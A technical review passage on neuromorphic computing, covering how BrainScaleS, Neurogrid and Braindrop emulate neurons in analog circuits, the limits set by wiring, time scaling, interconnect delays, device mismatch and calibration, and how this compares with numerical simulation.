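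Once started, the network needs no outside computer to keep it running. Vogginger and colleagues cite an experiment in which neurons on a wafer were still firing an hour after the initial stimulus. At 10,000 times biological speed, that hour equals nearly 14 months of biological time.

The analog circuits also reduce the number of digital addresses available to neurons. A synapse with a weight of zero still produces a small current, so to switch it off, the software has to give it a 4-bit address that no neuron uses. This takes up four of the 64 addresses on each bus. The repeaters need another to stay synchronised, which leaves 59 for neurons.

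Wiring is the main limit on network size in BrainScaleS. Before an experiment, mapping software assigns each neuron and synapse in a model to circuits on the wafer. It leaves out any synapse for which it finds no suitable circuit. Vogginger and Mayr measured this loss in random networks of 10,000 neurons, where every possible connection is equally likely. More than 10% of the synapses were lost at a connection probability of 1%, and more than 25% at a probability of 5%.

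The first of these networks needs about a million synapses, roughly 2% of those available on the wafer, but it is limited by access to them. In this test, most networks up to roughly this size combined eight circuits into each neuron, so a chip could send the spikes of 59 neurons on one bus. Every chip that receives those spikes needs at least one driver for that bus, a circuit that passes spikes from the bus into the synapse rows. A chip has 224 drivers, so it can receive spikes from at most 224 buses, or 224 × 59 = 13,216 neurons.

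Vogginger and Mayr calculated that networks up to that size could keep almost all their synapses at 1% probability, but the software began losing synapses at about 6,000 neurons. Only one in eight of the possible switches between buses and drivers exists, so a bus may be unable to reach a free driver. The chip then loses every synapse from the neurons on that bus.

They used the first version of the mapping software and expect the newer one to do better, but the 13,216-neuron limit for this arrangement comes from the hardware. Denser networks start losing synapses at smaller sizes. For connection probabilities of 8% or more, they estimate that a wafer with nearly 200,000 neuron circuits can hold between 3,360 and 6,720 neurons without loss. Lost synapses matter for any comparison with a brain, because the network can have the wrong connections even when every membrane closely follows its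 equation. Vogginger and Mayr argue that neuroscience models should lose no synapses at all, especially when the aim is to reproduce biological measurements.

### Connecting BrainScaleS-2 chips

BrainScaleS-2 synapses check all six address bits themselves, which by the same estimates allows larger networks without loss. However, nobody has built this generation as a whole wafer. In *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, Ilmberger and Schemmel (2026) connect separate chips through field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are reconfigurable digital chips. They took their measurements on a four-chip prototype. A fully equipped unit will have 24 chips, with about 12,000 neuron circuits and 3 million synapses. They envisage a system of at least 120 chips, with more than 61,000 neuron circuits and 15 million synapses, about a third of the totals on the earlier generation's wafer.

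A spike that leaves one of these chips goes to that chip's FPGA, which looks up a new label for it in a table. A central FPGA copies the spike to the other chips' FPGAs, and each of these translates the label into an address its chip can use. The trip takes 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds, or about a millisecond of biological time. This delay depends on the electronics, whereas delays in a brain depend partly on axon length. The layout makes the delay roughly equal for every pair of chips.

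The digital part also uses most of the power. The 24 FPGAs of a full unit need roughly 400 watts, and Ilmberger and Schemmel put their overhead at more than ten times the power of the neuromorphic chips. Much of this overhead comes from reusing boards designed for the wafer system. *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) proposes replacing most of the FPGAs with a mesh of small digital routing chips. The design tolerates the loss of a few spikes, on the grounds that biological synapses are also unreliable, but configuration data must arrive intact.

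Stradmann, Ilmberger and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable operation of research infrastructure for novel computing*, report 13 BrainScaleS-2 systems operating in Heidelberg. Between January 2024 and June 2025, more than 170 researchers ran an average of over 5,700 experiments a day on the platform. In July 2026, *BrainScaleS*, a user page from the European neuroscience research infrastructure EBRAINS, listed single BrainScaleS-2 chips, the first-generation wafer system and an older chip called Spikey as available. It did not list the multi-chip system, though Heidelberg has installed the first units. It is unclear whether Neurogrid still runs, and its latest major published results appear to be from 2021.

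### Which parts are emulated

| Part of the network | Neurogrid | BrainScaleS-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane potential | Continuous voltage | Continuous voltage |
| Synaptic input | Continuous conductance in a shared circuit | Continuous voltage on a shared wire, then a current |
| Dendrite | Continuous current in a shared grid | Continuous current through optional resistors between neuron circuits |
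| Spike on its way to other neurons | Digital address | Digital address |
| Pattern of connections | Tables in digital memory, plus position on the grid | Router settings and addresses in digital memory |
| Strength of a synapse | Analog setting common to a shared circuit | 6-bit number, converted into a current at each spike |

Neurogrid and BrainScaleS physically emulate what happens in a neuron from the arrival of a spike until the neuron fires. They then send the spike to the next neuron's synapse as data. This differs from simulating the axon numerically, because the router only moves an address and never calculates a voltage. Learning is the only biological process that BrainScaleS-2 calculates step by step, and it does so using analog measurements.

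Neurogrid and BrainScaleS treat spikes as data, which is easy to defend if only the presence and timing of a spike matter to other neurons, as in the integrate-and-fire model. Neither system emulates the membrane of the axon, whose channels regenerate the spike as it travels. Hodgkin and Huxley worked out their equations on this part of the neuron.

Any claim that these machines share a brain's physical quantities therefore applies to the individual neurons and their inputs. It needs qualification for the whole network, because signals between neurons always pass through a digital stage. The bits in that stage are also physical states, and they cause the next pulse of current. But they do so as a code, and a user can rewire the network by changing them without altering any neuron circuit.

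## Why accelerated circuits run faster, and what must be rescaled with them

The acceleration factor of a neuromorphic system is the number of seconds of biological time it emulates in one second of real time. It is about 1,000 for BrainScaleS-2 and 10,000 for the first-generation wafer. This speed comes mostly from the small size of the components. The equations still hold as long as everything else in the network speeds up by the same factor, but some parts of the network don't speed up by that factor.

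### Capacitance over conductance

In the bench circuit described earlier, a capacitance of 200 picofarads and a leak conductance of 10 nanosiemens give a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A neuron circuit on BrainScaleS-2 has room for only about 2 picofarads. With a leak conductance of 100 nanosiemens, its time constant is 2 pF / 100 nS = 20 microseconds. The capacitance is a hundred times smaller and the conductance ten times larger, so the circuit is a thousand times faster.

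| | Bench circuit | Chip-sized circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 200 pF | 2 pF |
| Leak conductance | 10 nS | 100 nS |
| Time constant | 20 ms | 20 µs |
| Input current | 200 pA | 2 nA |
| Level the input would hold | 20 mV above rest | 20 mV above rest |
| First spike | 27.7 ms | 27.7 µs |
| Firing rate | 36 per second | 36,000 per second |

The input current has to increase tenfold because the leak conductance did. With the original 200 picoamperes, the membrane would settle only 2 millivolts above rest and the neuron would never fire.

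*Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* (Petrovici, Vogginger et al., 2014) attributes the BrainScaleS wafer's speed to its densely packed circuits, which keep the capacitances small. With so little capacitance, slow neurons are harder to build than fast ones. A 20-millisecond time constant with 2 picofarads needs a leak conductance of 0.1 nanosiemens, equivalent to a resistance of 10 gigaohms, and currents of a few picoamperes. Neurogrid's subthreshold circuits can work with very small currents, whereas the larger currents in BrainScaleS charge and drain the capacitors faster.

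Users can change the speedup factor by adjusting the conductances. Petrovici and colleagues give a range of 1,000 to 100,000 for the wafer, and Schemmel, the principal architect of BrainScaleS-2, reports that earlier chips achieved factors across that range. The factor also depends on which neuron the circuit represents. A circuit with a time constant of 20 microseconds is 1,000 times faster than a neuron whose time constant is 20 milliseconds, and 500 times faster than one whose time constant is 10 milliseconds.

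### The same solution at any speed

The two circuits in the table behave identically if each is timed by its own time constant. Let s = t/τ, and let u be the membrane's height above rest as a fraction of the threshold's height, so that the neuron fires at u = 1. The leaky integrate-and-fire equation becomes

du/ds = −u + i

where i is the level at which the input would eventually hold the membrane. No seconds, farads or siemens remain. In the example i = 20/15 = 4/3, so

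u(s) = (4/3)(1 − e^(−s))

and the neuron fires at s = ln 4 = 1.386. Multiplying by τ turns this into 27.7 milliseconds for one circuit and 27.7 microseconds for the other.

The same argument applies to a whole network of AdEx neurons. In each of its differential equations, one side is a time constant multiplied by a rate of change, and the other depends on time only through the voltages, currents and inputs. If V(t) is a solution, V(αt) changes α times as fast. Dividing each time constant by α cancels this exactly, so V(αt) solves the accelerated network's equations. The threshold and reset rules refer only to voltages, so they need no adjustment.

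For this to work, the circuit's synaptic decay times, adaptation time constant, pause after each spike and spike transmission delays must also be α times shorter, and its input must run α times as fast. Every spike then occurs at 1/α of its original time. If any of these durations stays the same, the circuit emulates a different network. For example, adding leak channels to a cell shortens its membrane time constant but does not make its sodium channels open faster.

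### Delays and bandwidth

The time a spike takes to cross a digital link depends on clocks and routing logic, not on the neurons' conductances. A delay of 1 microsecond equals 1 millisecond of biological time at an acceleration factor of 1,000, and 10 milliseconds at 10,000. Suppose two neurons on different chips each fire the moment the other's spike arrives. A round trip takes 2 microseconds, so each neuron fires 500 times per biological second at the lower factor and 50 times at the higher one.

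Ilmberger and Schemmel measured delays of 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds between BrainScaleS-2 chips. The two hops between FPGAs take only 0.3 microseconds of this. Much of the rest is spent synchronising clocks, looking up addresses, and moving spikes between each chip and its own FPGA. They ran the links at 5 gigabits per second instead of the available 8 because the encoding they could use at the lower rate adds less delay. In the worst case, arrival times varied by about 15% of the median delay.

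At a factor of 1,000, these delays are about a tenth of a typical membrane time constant. At 10,000 they would be about as long as the time constant. If a model needs a shorter delay than the link can provide, the user has to slow everything else down. A model with delays of 0.5 milliseconds and a link that takes 1 microsecond needs a factor of 500 rather than 1,000, so the user has to double every time constant on the chip. Ilmberger and Schemmel suggest lowering the factor in this way, within the range that the circuits allow. Lengthening a delay is easier, because digital logic can hold a spike until a set time.

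The wafer's direct wiring is faster. Petrovici and colleagues report a delay of 120 nanoseconds for a connection within one chip, and typically less than 100 nanoseconds more for one that crosses the wafer. At a speedup factor of 10,000, these delays correspond to 1.2 to 2.2 milliseconds of biological time, and the user can't adjust them.

Acceleration also multiplies the number of spikes per second that a link must carry. Vogginger and colleagues measured the link that brings outside spikes to one chip on the wafer. It can deliver a spike every 56 nanoseconds, or about 18 million a second. At an acceleration factor of 10,000, this is only about 1,800 per biological second, enough for 180 input neurons that each fire ten times a second. With randomly timed input, the link began to lose spikes at about 1,600 per biological second, because the spikes sometimes bunched together and overfilled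 the buffer. The delay was normally 2.3 milliseconds of biological time, but it rose to 10.7 milliseconds when regular input overloaded the link.

Queueing distorts the input even when no spike is lost. Vogginger and colleagues measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between spikes by the mean interval. This ratio is 0 for a perfectly regular train and about 1 for a random one. A random train of 1,000 spikes per biological second arrived with a ratio of about 0.8, so the network received a more regular input than the modeller had specified.

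The Ethernet connection to the host computer is too slow to supply spikes during a run, so the software loads them into memory next to the FPGA beforehand. This memory holds 125 million spikes, enough to drive 1,000 inputs at ten spikes a second for 3.5 hours of biological time, which the wafer runs through in 1.3 seconds. Because the spikes are known in advance, the FPGA can also release them early to cancel the link's usual delay, but it can't do this for spikes that a network or a robot has yet to produce.

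### Learning to play Pong

The processors that calculate new synaptic weights on BrainScaleS-2 run at their own clock speed. In one experiment that Pehle and colleagues describe, the processors updated the weights about once a millisecond, or once per second of the network's time. These updates are too infrequent to follow individual spikes, so the analog sensors in the synapses accumulate measurements until a processor reads them.

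Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2018), in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, used this arrangement to teach a chip a simplified version of Pong, a video game in which a paddle has to catch a bouncing ball. Their prototype had 32 neurons and 1,024 synapses, and its processor simulated the ball and paddle. The field had 32 columns, each with its own input channel and its own neuron. In each round, the channel for the ball's column sent 20 spikes to all the neurons, and the paddle moved towards the column of the neuron that fired most. The reward was 1 if that was the ball's column. It fell by 0.3 for each column of error, and was zero if the error was more than three columns. The processor then changed each weight by

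Δw = β (R − R̄) A

Here β is the learning rate, R the reward, and R̄ a running average of earlier rewards for the same ball position. A is the synapse's record of how closely the neuron's spikes followed the input. A synapse became stronger if it helped produce a better result than usual, and weaker if the result was worse.

Noise in the analog circuits made the neurons respond slightly differently each time, so the network tried different moves. An equivalent simulation in NEST learned nothing until Wunderlich and colleagues added noise. After 50,000 rounds, the calibrated chip aimed well enough to catch the ball in 93% of the columns on average.

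Each round took 400 microseconds. The network ran for 220 microseconds, covering 200 milliseconds of biological time, and the processor used the other 180 to update the weights and the game. The effective acceleration over a whole round was therefore 500. The 50,000 rounds took 25 seconds, including about 5 for setup, while NEST and its accompanying Python code took 40 minutes on one core of a desktop processor.

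That comparison overstates the chip's advantage, because most of the 40 minutes was spent on learning calculations in Python that Wunderlich and colleagues had not optimised for speed. NEST simulated the network's part of a round in 1.2 milliseconds without noise and 4.3 with it, already much faster than real time. For the network alone, the chip was between 5 and 20 times faster. The difference in energy use was larger. The chip used about 23 microjoules per round, including learning and the game, while the desktop processor used at least 29 millijoules to simulate the network alone. The chip's figure excludes the FPGA and other parts of the board.

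Speed is most useful when an experiment needs many runs. Pehle and colleagues describe a small network on the chip that steers a virtual bee back to its nest after it has wandered away. Each flight takes 200 milliseconds and represents 200 seconds of biological time. Comparing different settings over 4,200 flights took about 14 minutes instead of 9.6 days, and an evolutionary search with 200 generations of 1,000 bees took 12 hours instead of 448 days. The longer times are for a network running at biological speed, so they don't show how the chip compares with a fast digital simulation. Kaiser and colleagues recorded 600,000 responses of a silicon neuron, each 1.6 milliseconds long, to train a program that infers a neuron's settings from its voltage. The recordings add up to 16 minutes of circuit time, or 11 days of biological time.

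### Sensors and bodies at ordinary speed

In the Pong and bee experiments, the processor also simulated the surroundings, so the ball and the bee moved at the network's pace. Real objects don't speed up, so at an acceleration factor of 1,000, a half-second hand movement lasts more than eight minutes on the neurons' timescale. *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture* (Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2020) points out that analog neurons are harder to slow down or halt than digital ones. A digital simulation can pause until a robot's arm has moved, but the capacitors in an analog circuit keep leaking charge.

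Schreiber and colleagues tried to build a body fast enough for accelerated neurons. In their device, the PlayPen, two motors move a light sensor over a screen, and the moving parts are as light and simple as they could make them. Pehle and colleagues report that it used the type of actuator that positions hard drive heads, which can respond to pulses of about 10 microseconds. The network learned to steer the sensor towards the brightest spot, but the movements still oscillated with a period of about 10 milliseconds, which is 10 seconds on the neurons' accelerated timescale. Pehle and colleagues concede that the chip could control the device only "in slow motion".

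Another approach is to use tasks that are already fast. *Closing the loop* (Stradmann and Schemmel, 2024) connected BrainScaleS-2 to a brushless electric motor, which turns only if a controller switches the currents in its coils at the right moments. The interface carries up to 1.5 million spikes a second, with a round trip of 1.2 microseconds. Six neurons with time constants of 20 microseconds learned to imitate a conventional controller and kept the motor turning. Such motors often exceed 10,000 revolutions a minute, but this one was rated at 205, so the demonstration hardly tested the chip's speed.

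Locating a sound makes better use of the circuit's acceleration. A sound from one side reaches the nearer ear first, and the brain can infer the direction from the delay. Stradmann, Schemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of analog signals on accelerated neuromorphic hardware*, placed two microphones 51 millimetres apart, so the delay was at most 149 microseconds. That is 1% of a 15-millisecond time constant and would hardly affect when an ordinary model neuron fires. They set the chip's time constants to 15 microseconds, so the longest delay lasted about ten time constants.

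The microphone signals passed through a few voltage-limiting components and then went onto the membranes of two silicon neurons, without being converted to numbers or spikes. A sudden noise made each neuron fire and send a wave of spikes along its own chain of 50 delay stages, each adding about 3.8 microseconds. The two waves travelled in opposite directions past a shared row of neurons that fired only when spikes from both chains arrived together. If the sound came from the left, the left wave had a head start and the waves met further along its chain, so the position of the neuron that fired indicated the sound's direction. The design simplifies a model that Jeffress proposed in 1948.

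One of the chip's processors read out the position and turned a small owl figure towards the sound. To test accuracy, Stradmann and colleagues played a recorded clap with different delays between the two channels, 100 times for each delay. The detected position changed in proportion to the delay, with a spread of 2 to 4 positions. Several neighbouring neurons often fired when ideally only one would have. The output came 0.5 milliseconds after the sound began, but the motor took far longer to turn the owl.

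The neurons in this experiment had short time constants because the task needed them, not because the chip was running a slower network at high speed. The sound arrived in real time. Animals detect such small differences with neurons that work in milliseconds, and in the Jeffress model nerve fibres supply the delays that the chip produced with chains of neurons. The digital readout was slower than the neurons. The processor took 55 microseconds, nearly four neuron time constants, to check all the neurons once, and after each detection it waited 200 milliseconds for the system to settle before checking again.

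## Device mismatch, noise and calibration

Neuron circuits on an analog chip behave differently even when they have the same settings. Much of the difference is permanent, because no manufacturing process makes two transistors exactly alike, a problem called device mismatch. The differences also shift as the chip warms or cools. Noise makes even a single circuit respond differently when a user repeats an experiment. A user can measure a permanent difference once and correct for it, but the correction becomes inaccurate when the temperature changes, and no stored correction can cancel noise.

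### How large the errors are

Mismatch has its largest effect in subthreshold circuits. Suppose one transistor's threshold voltage is 5 millivolts lower than its neighbour's. With κ = 0.7 and a thermal voltage of 25 millivolts, its current at the same gate voltage is larger by a factor of

e^(0.7 × 5/25) = e^0.14 ≈ 1.15

or 15%. A shift of 20 millivolts makes the current 75% larger. In a transistor running 300 millivolts above threshold, where current grows as the square of that excess, the 5-millivolt shift changes the current by only about 3%.

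*Braindrop* (Neckar, Fok and colleagues, 2018) describes a dilemma in choosing transistor sizes and currents. Small transistors fit more neurons on the chip, but their thresholds vary more from one transistor to the next than those of larger transistors. Small currents save power, but they are exponentially sensitive to that variation and to temperature.

Summ, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of temperature on a BrainScaleS-2 chip in *Beyond Noise*. They used a non-spiking mode in which the synapses multiply inputs by weights and the neuron circuits add up the results, so they could compare every output with the exact answer. They measured each neuron's systematic error as its average error over 100 multiplications, and its noise as the scatter around that average. At the normal operating temperature of 40 °C, noise was larger than systematic error for most neurons, though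 in a few the systematic error was far larger.

They then heated the chip to about 90 °C with a heat gun. The neurons' average errors changed by different amounts and in different directions, and one neuron that had been badly off partly recovered. The total error grew relative to the signal, mainly because heating upset the balance that calibration had achieved at the lower temperature. Noise accounted for little of the growth.

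Wunderlich and colleagues attribute the noise on their BrainScaleS-2 prototype to heat, interference between neighbouring circuits, and the limited stability of the stored settings. The capacitors that hold these settings are refreshed one or two thousand times a second and slowly lose charge in between. The older BrainScaleS wafer stores its settings differently, and each rewriting produces a slightly different voltage, so the same network changes slightly each time it is loaded.

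The effect of noise depends on how close a neuron is to a boundary between two behaviours. When Kaiser and colleagues ran one silicon neuron 100 times with settings that normally produced a single spike, it stayed silent in 4 runs. With different settings, it fired twice in 76 of 100 runs and once in the other 24.

### Calibrating each circuit

In *An Accelerated LIF Neuronal Network Array* (2018), Aamir, Stradmann and colleagues measured the neuron circuits on several copies of an early BrainScaleS-2 prototype before and after calibration. The spreads below are standard deviations relative to the mean.

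| Property | Target | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane time constant | 1 µs | 19.3% | 3.0% |
| Membrane time constant | 10 µs | 40.9% | 4.5% |
| Membrane time constant | 20 µs | 42.3% | 11.5% |
| Synaptic time constant | 10 µs | 20.7% | 1.8% |
| Synaptic time constant | 20 µs | 19.9% | 5.6% |
| Pause after a spike | 25 µs | 18.9% | 2.1% |

Calibrating a membrane time constant involved setting the leak circuit's bias current, releasing the membrane at 600 millivolts and timing its decay towards a resting potential of 400 millivolts. Repeating this at other bias currents produced data for a fitted curve for each neuron, which gives the bias current needed for a desired time constant. The method can't extend a circuit's range. Some neurons could not reach 20 microseconds at any setting, which is partly why the spread in time constants remained large at that target.

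Amplifiers need a separate correction because a mismatch between an amplifier's two input transistors makes it output a current even when its inputs are equal. Aamir and colleagues cancelled most of this current by adjusting a reference voltage, then used a bias current to reduce the rest to below 5 nanoamperes. At a time constant of 10 microseconds, that is still enough to shift the resting potential by about 20 millivolts, compared with the membrane's working range of up to 1.2 volts.

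Sometimes the quantity to calibrate isn't directly measurable. *Six networks on a universal neuromorphic computing substrate* (2012) describes an earlier Heidelberg chip on which this was true of the leak conductance. The remedy was to let each neuron fire steadily and infer the time constant from the intervals between its spikes. After the pause that follows a spike, the membrane takes a time

τ ln((E_L − V_reset)/(E_L − V_th))

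to climb from the reset voltage to the threshold V_th, so a user who knows the three voltages can solve for τ.

In the full AdEx circuit, many of the 24 analog settings interact. Schemmel and colleagues therefore developed the calibration before the chip existed. They simulated many copies of the circuit with random transistor errors, measured each virtual neuron, and checked that they could find settings that reproduced several of the published firing patterns.

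These methods require separate settings for each neuron, which some chips lack. On DYNAP-SE, another mixed-signal chip with AdEx-type neurons, all neurons in a core share one group of settings. *Harnessing Slow Dynamics in Neuromorphic Computation* (2019) notes that mismatch therefore makes every neuron in the core behave differently. A user can record the chip's spikes but not its membrane voltages.

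Even a small remaining error matters if a model depends on exact spike times. Two neurons whose firing intervals differ by 4.5% are half a cycle apart after about 11 spikes.

### Inferring settings from a recording

Calibration starts from the model's parameters and finds matching circuit settings. Kaiser and colleagues instead started from a recorded voltage and asked which settings could have produced it. They varied seven AdEx parameters, each over its full range, which allows about 10^21 combinations.

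They first recorded the neuron's response to a one-millisecond step of current under 50,000 random combinations of settings. About 98% of the responses had either no spikes or more than 40. They trained a classifier on these data to predict which combinations would give a moderate number of spikes, and used it to help collect the 600,000 training examples. They then trained a neural network to estimate a probability distribution over the seven settings from a recording. One version used hand-chosen features, such as firing rate and time to first spike. In the other, a second network learned to summarize the whole voltage trace.

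*Reproduction of AdEx dynamics on neuromorphic hardware through data embedding*, an earlier paper from 2024, applied simulation-based inference to the same chip. Kaiser and colleagues explain that the algorithm in their earlier studies had to be retrained for every target recording, whereas the new network handles any recording of the same kind.

Kaiser and colleagues tested the result by running the chip with the most probable settings and comparing the new voltage with the target. Both versions usually reproduced the number and rhythm of the spikes, and the version that used the whole trace also followed the voltage between spikes more closely. But with the inferred settings, the first spike tended to come too early and the dips after spikes tended to be too deep. They also report signs that the distributions were biased and gave inaccurate estimates of uncertainty.

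Some parameters were also hard to determine. The effective threshold and the slope factor were strongly correlated, so a change in one could offset a change in the other. Widely different values of the spike-triggered adaptation also fitted the same recording. A close match in voltage is therefore weak evidence that the circuit has the same parameters as its target. The targets here came from the chip itself, so a good match was possible in principle. It may not be possible for recordings from living neurons, which Kaiser and colleagues plan to try next.

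### What mismatch does to a network

In 2014, Petrovici and colleagues studied how such errors affect whole networks. They used a detailed software simulation of the BrainScaleS wafer and assumed that random errors affected only the synaptic weights, with a spread of 20%. The simulation also included lost synapses and delays that the user can't adjust.

Their largest test was a random network of 22,445 neurons that sustains its own irregular firing. The network lost 28.1% of its synapses when the software mapped it to the wafer. The average firing rate rose only from 13.4 to 15.5 spikes a second, but rates varied far more between neurons. Their standard deviation divided by the mean rose from 0.107 to 0.726.

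Petrovici and colleagues corrected this by adjusting the neurons' thresholds after each run, raising them for neurons that fired more often than the target rate and lowering them for those that fired less often. After ten rounds, the average rate was 13.6 and the relative spread was 0.212, still twice the original spread. The average correlation between neurons was tiny in every version, but it was further from the original after the correction than before.

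Another test used a model of memory in which groups of neurons switch on together. Most of the damage occurred because each main neuron received all its background input through a single synapse, so one bad weight could silence a neuron or make it fire constantly. Independent errors partly cancel across many synapses, so a 50% spread in individual weights becomes about 5% in the average of 100. Spreading the background input over 100 sources restored most of the network's behaviour. A third model, a chain of neuron groups that pass on a synchronised burst, failed mainly because of the short fixed delays, but Petrovici and colleagues were able to restore its behaviour too.

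The repeated adjustment needs a target firing rate, which in this study came from a numerical simulation of the ideal network. It corrects only errors that stay the same from run to run, and a user has to redo it whenever the network's connections change.

Later work on the real wafer mostly adjusted the weights until the hardware performed a task. Vogginger and colleagues recall that in 2016 the wafer could not yet run more complex models, because the software lacked neuron calibration and a robust way to handle faulty components. The experiments they cite from the following years include a network that classified handwritten images and one that sampled from probability distributions. Both experiments used this approach, so their success doesn't establish that compensation on the real wafer can restore the detailed activity of a reference network.

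### Training with the chip in the loop

For the handwritten images, the researchers first trained a conventional neural network in software, converted it to a spiking network and loaded it onto the wafer. They then used in-the-loop training, running the images through the hardware and recording the spikes. A host computer treated the recorded spikes as the network's activity, calculated how each weight should change to reduce the error, and wrote the new weights to the wafer for the next run. The calculation assumes an idealised network, but the recorded activity includes the effects of every mismatched circuit. The wafer reached 95% accuracy, compared with 97% for the software network.

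Summ and colleagues tested the method under changing temperatures, with a network that sorted spoken commands into ten classes. Training in software with artificial noise made the network more robust than training without it, but in-the-loop training generally gave the best results. Those networks lost accuracy quickly once the chip was hotter than its calibration temperature. Calibrating for the hot end of the range therefore helped, and one network remained accurate from 40 to 90 °C.

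*Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) combines in-the-loop training on DYNAP-SE with a coarser calibration. It measures how one neuron's firing rate depends on another's at different synaptic weights, and uses these curves to choose a workable range of weights for training.

Learning on the chip can also compensate for device mismatch. In the Pong experiment, Wunderlich and colleagues found that the synaptic weights adapted to how easily each neuron fired, which reduced the need for precise calibration. Because the learned weights suit that chip's particular errors, a trained system is harder to copy to another chip.

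### Braindrop's use of mismatch

Braindrop, a chip with 4,096 subthreshold neurons, relies on mismatch instead of correcting it. The user specifies a differential equation, and software works out how a group of neurons can implement it. The method comes from the Neural Engineering Framework, a theory of how groups of spiking neurons can represent and transform quantities.

The software first measures each neuron's tuning curve, its firing rate at different values of the input x. It then looks for decoding weights such that the weighted sum of the curves approximates the desired function. If the columns of a matrix A hold the measured curves, y the desired output and D the weights, the software minimises

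‖AD − y‖² + λ‖D‖²

where the λ term discourages very large weights.

A small example shows why the neurons must differ. Suppose one neuron fires at rate x for inputs x from 0 to 1, and another stays silent up to 0.5 and then fires at rate x − 0.5. The first rate minus twice the second rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. If both neurons started firing at 0, every weighted sum of their rates would be a straight line. Neckar and colleagues fitted a smooth curve with 3, 8 and then 30 neurons, chosen from 1,024 measured ones, to show how the approximation improves with more neurons.

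When a group has more neurons than the function needs, many combinations of weights give nearly the same output, so the software can choose one in which the changes due to temperature cancel. Feeding the decoded output back to the group's input through synapses that average it over time turns the function into a differential equation.

This makes individual neurons easier to use but no longer matches any of them to a particular cell. The user specifies, and can check, the behaviour of the group. A Braindrop circuit still has a membrane voltage that follows a neuron-like equation, but the software would work with any other set of sufficiently varied curves.

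### Comparison with living neurons

Living neurons vary too. In recordings from human inhibitory neurons, *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) reports that voltage differed between cells by about 9%, spike width by 32% and spike count by 109%. Between repeated trials on the same cell, spike count differed by 47% in one class of cells and by 11% in another. These figures measure the relative difference between recordings, not the spread of a circuit parameter, so they can't be compared directly with those in the table above. They still suggest that identical neurons, like those within each cell type of Petrovici and colleagues' reference network, are unrealistic.

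Mismatch does not make a chip more like a brain, because living neurons can compensate for their own variation. Small accidents in manufacture can make a silicon neuron's time constant too long or its leak unusually weak, and another parameter, such as the threshold, changes to compensate only if a calibration routine or a learning rule adjusts it. A living neuron can adjust its channels in response to its own activity. An excess of one channel can offset a shortage of another, so cells with different channels may still fire alike. We can't tell from the recordings how much of the variation between cells comes from such regulation and how much is accidental.

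## Numerical simulation of the same networks

Device mismatch doesn't affect a digital computer's results, because small differences between transistors don't change whether a voltage counts as high or low. Numerical simulation has its own errors, from dividing time into steps and storing numbers with limited precision. Several digital machines simulate large networks faster than real time.

### One time step

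The neuron model that Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, used for the brain of a fruit fly makes a convenient example. Each neuron has two variables, the height v of its membrane potential above rest and an input g, which jumps when a spike arrives and then decays. With times in milliseconds and both variables in millivolts,

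20 dv/dt = g − v

5 dg/dt = −g

When v exceeds 7, the neuron fires, v and g return to zero, and the neuron stays inactive for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike reaches other neurons 1.8 milliseconds later and adds 0.275 millivolts times the connection's weight to each receiving neuron's g.

Using Euler's method with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a computer repeats four operations:

1. It takes the spikes that are due now from a buffer and adds their weighted contributions to g in the receiving neurons.
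2. It updates every active neuron. The new g is 0.98 times the old g, and the new v is the old v plus 0.005 × (g − v).
3. It compares every v with 7. Where v is higher, it records a spike, resets the neuron and keeps it inactive for 22 steps.
4. For each neuron that fired, it looks up the receiving neurons and enters the spike in the buffer 18 steps ahead.

Ten thousand rounds cover one second of the fly's time.

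If a resting neuron receives one spike through a connection with a weight of 200, g jumps to 55 and the exact solution for v passes 7 after 4.27 milliseconds. Euler's method gives 4.2 milliseconds with the steps above and 4 milliseconds with steps of 1 millisecond. The longer step also can't represent a delay of 1.8 milliseconds or an inactive period of 2.2 milliseconds, so Wang and colleagues rounded both to 2 when they tried it.

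### Errors and exact repetition

Between spikes, the equations of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron have an exact solution, so a program can multiply by the correct exponential factor at each step instead of approximating the slope. NEST does this, according to *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2026), a review of digital simulators and neuromorphic machines. The method removes Euler's error but still places spikes on a time grid. The neuron in the first worked example, which should fire at 27.73 milliseconds, would fire at 27.8. Two neurons that should fire at 27.71 and 27.79 would appear to fire at the same time. NEST can also calculate spike times between grid points, and a 2018 study used this more precise method to check the accuracy of the ordinary one.

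Rounding adds another error. NEST stores numbers to about 16 significant digits. SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic computer from the University of Manchester, uses 32-bit fixed-point numbers, which are whole multiples of a smallest unit. As an exaggerated example, suppose that unit is 0.001 millivolts and a neuron without input is 0.05 millivolts above rest. In a step of 0.1 milliseconds, its potential should fall by 0.00025 millivolts. That change rounds to zero, so the neuron never returns to rest. A shorter step would make the change even smaller, so reducing the step-size error can increase the rounding error.

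These errors can be identical in every run. Even "random" input comes from a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called a seed. Senk and colleagues report that neuroAIx, a simulator built from FPGAs, can replay a simulation bit for bit. A researcher can therefore repeat a run, change one synapse halfway through, and attribute every later difference to that change. This would not work on BrainScaleS-2, because even a single silicon neuron's spike times drift from those in earlier runs.

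A simulation repeats exactly only if it performs the same operations in the same order. Rounded sums can depend on the order of addition, so a different machine may get a different last digit. In a network with many feedback connections, that difference can eventually shift the timing of one spike, which shifts the timing of others. For this reason, neuroAIx and NEST agree only in the statistics of their spikes.

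### The cortical microcircuit

The usual test for large simulations is a model that Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the neurons and synapses beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface, in four layers with an excitatory and an inhibitory population each. It has about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses (Senk, 2026, *The cortical microcircuit challenge*). The neurons are plain leaky integrate-and-fire units. At first, simulating one second of the model's time took several minutes.

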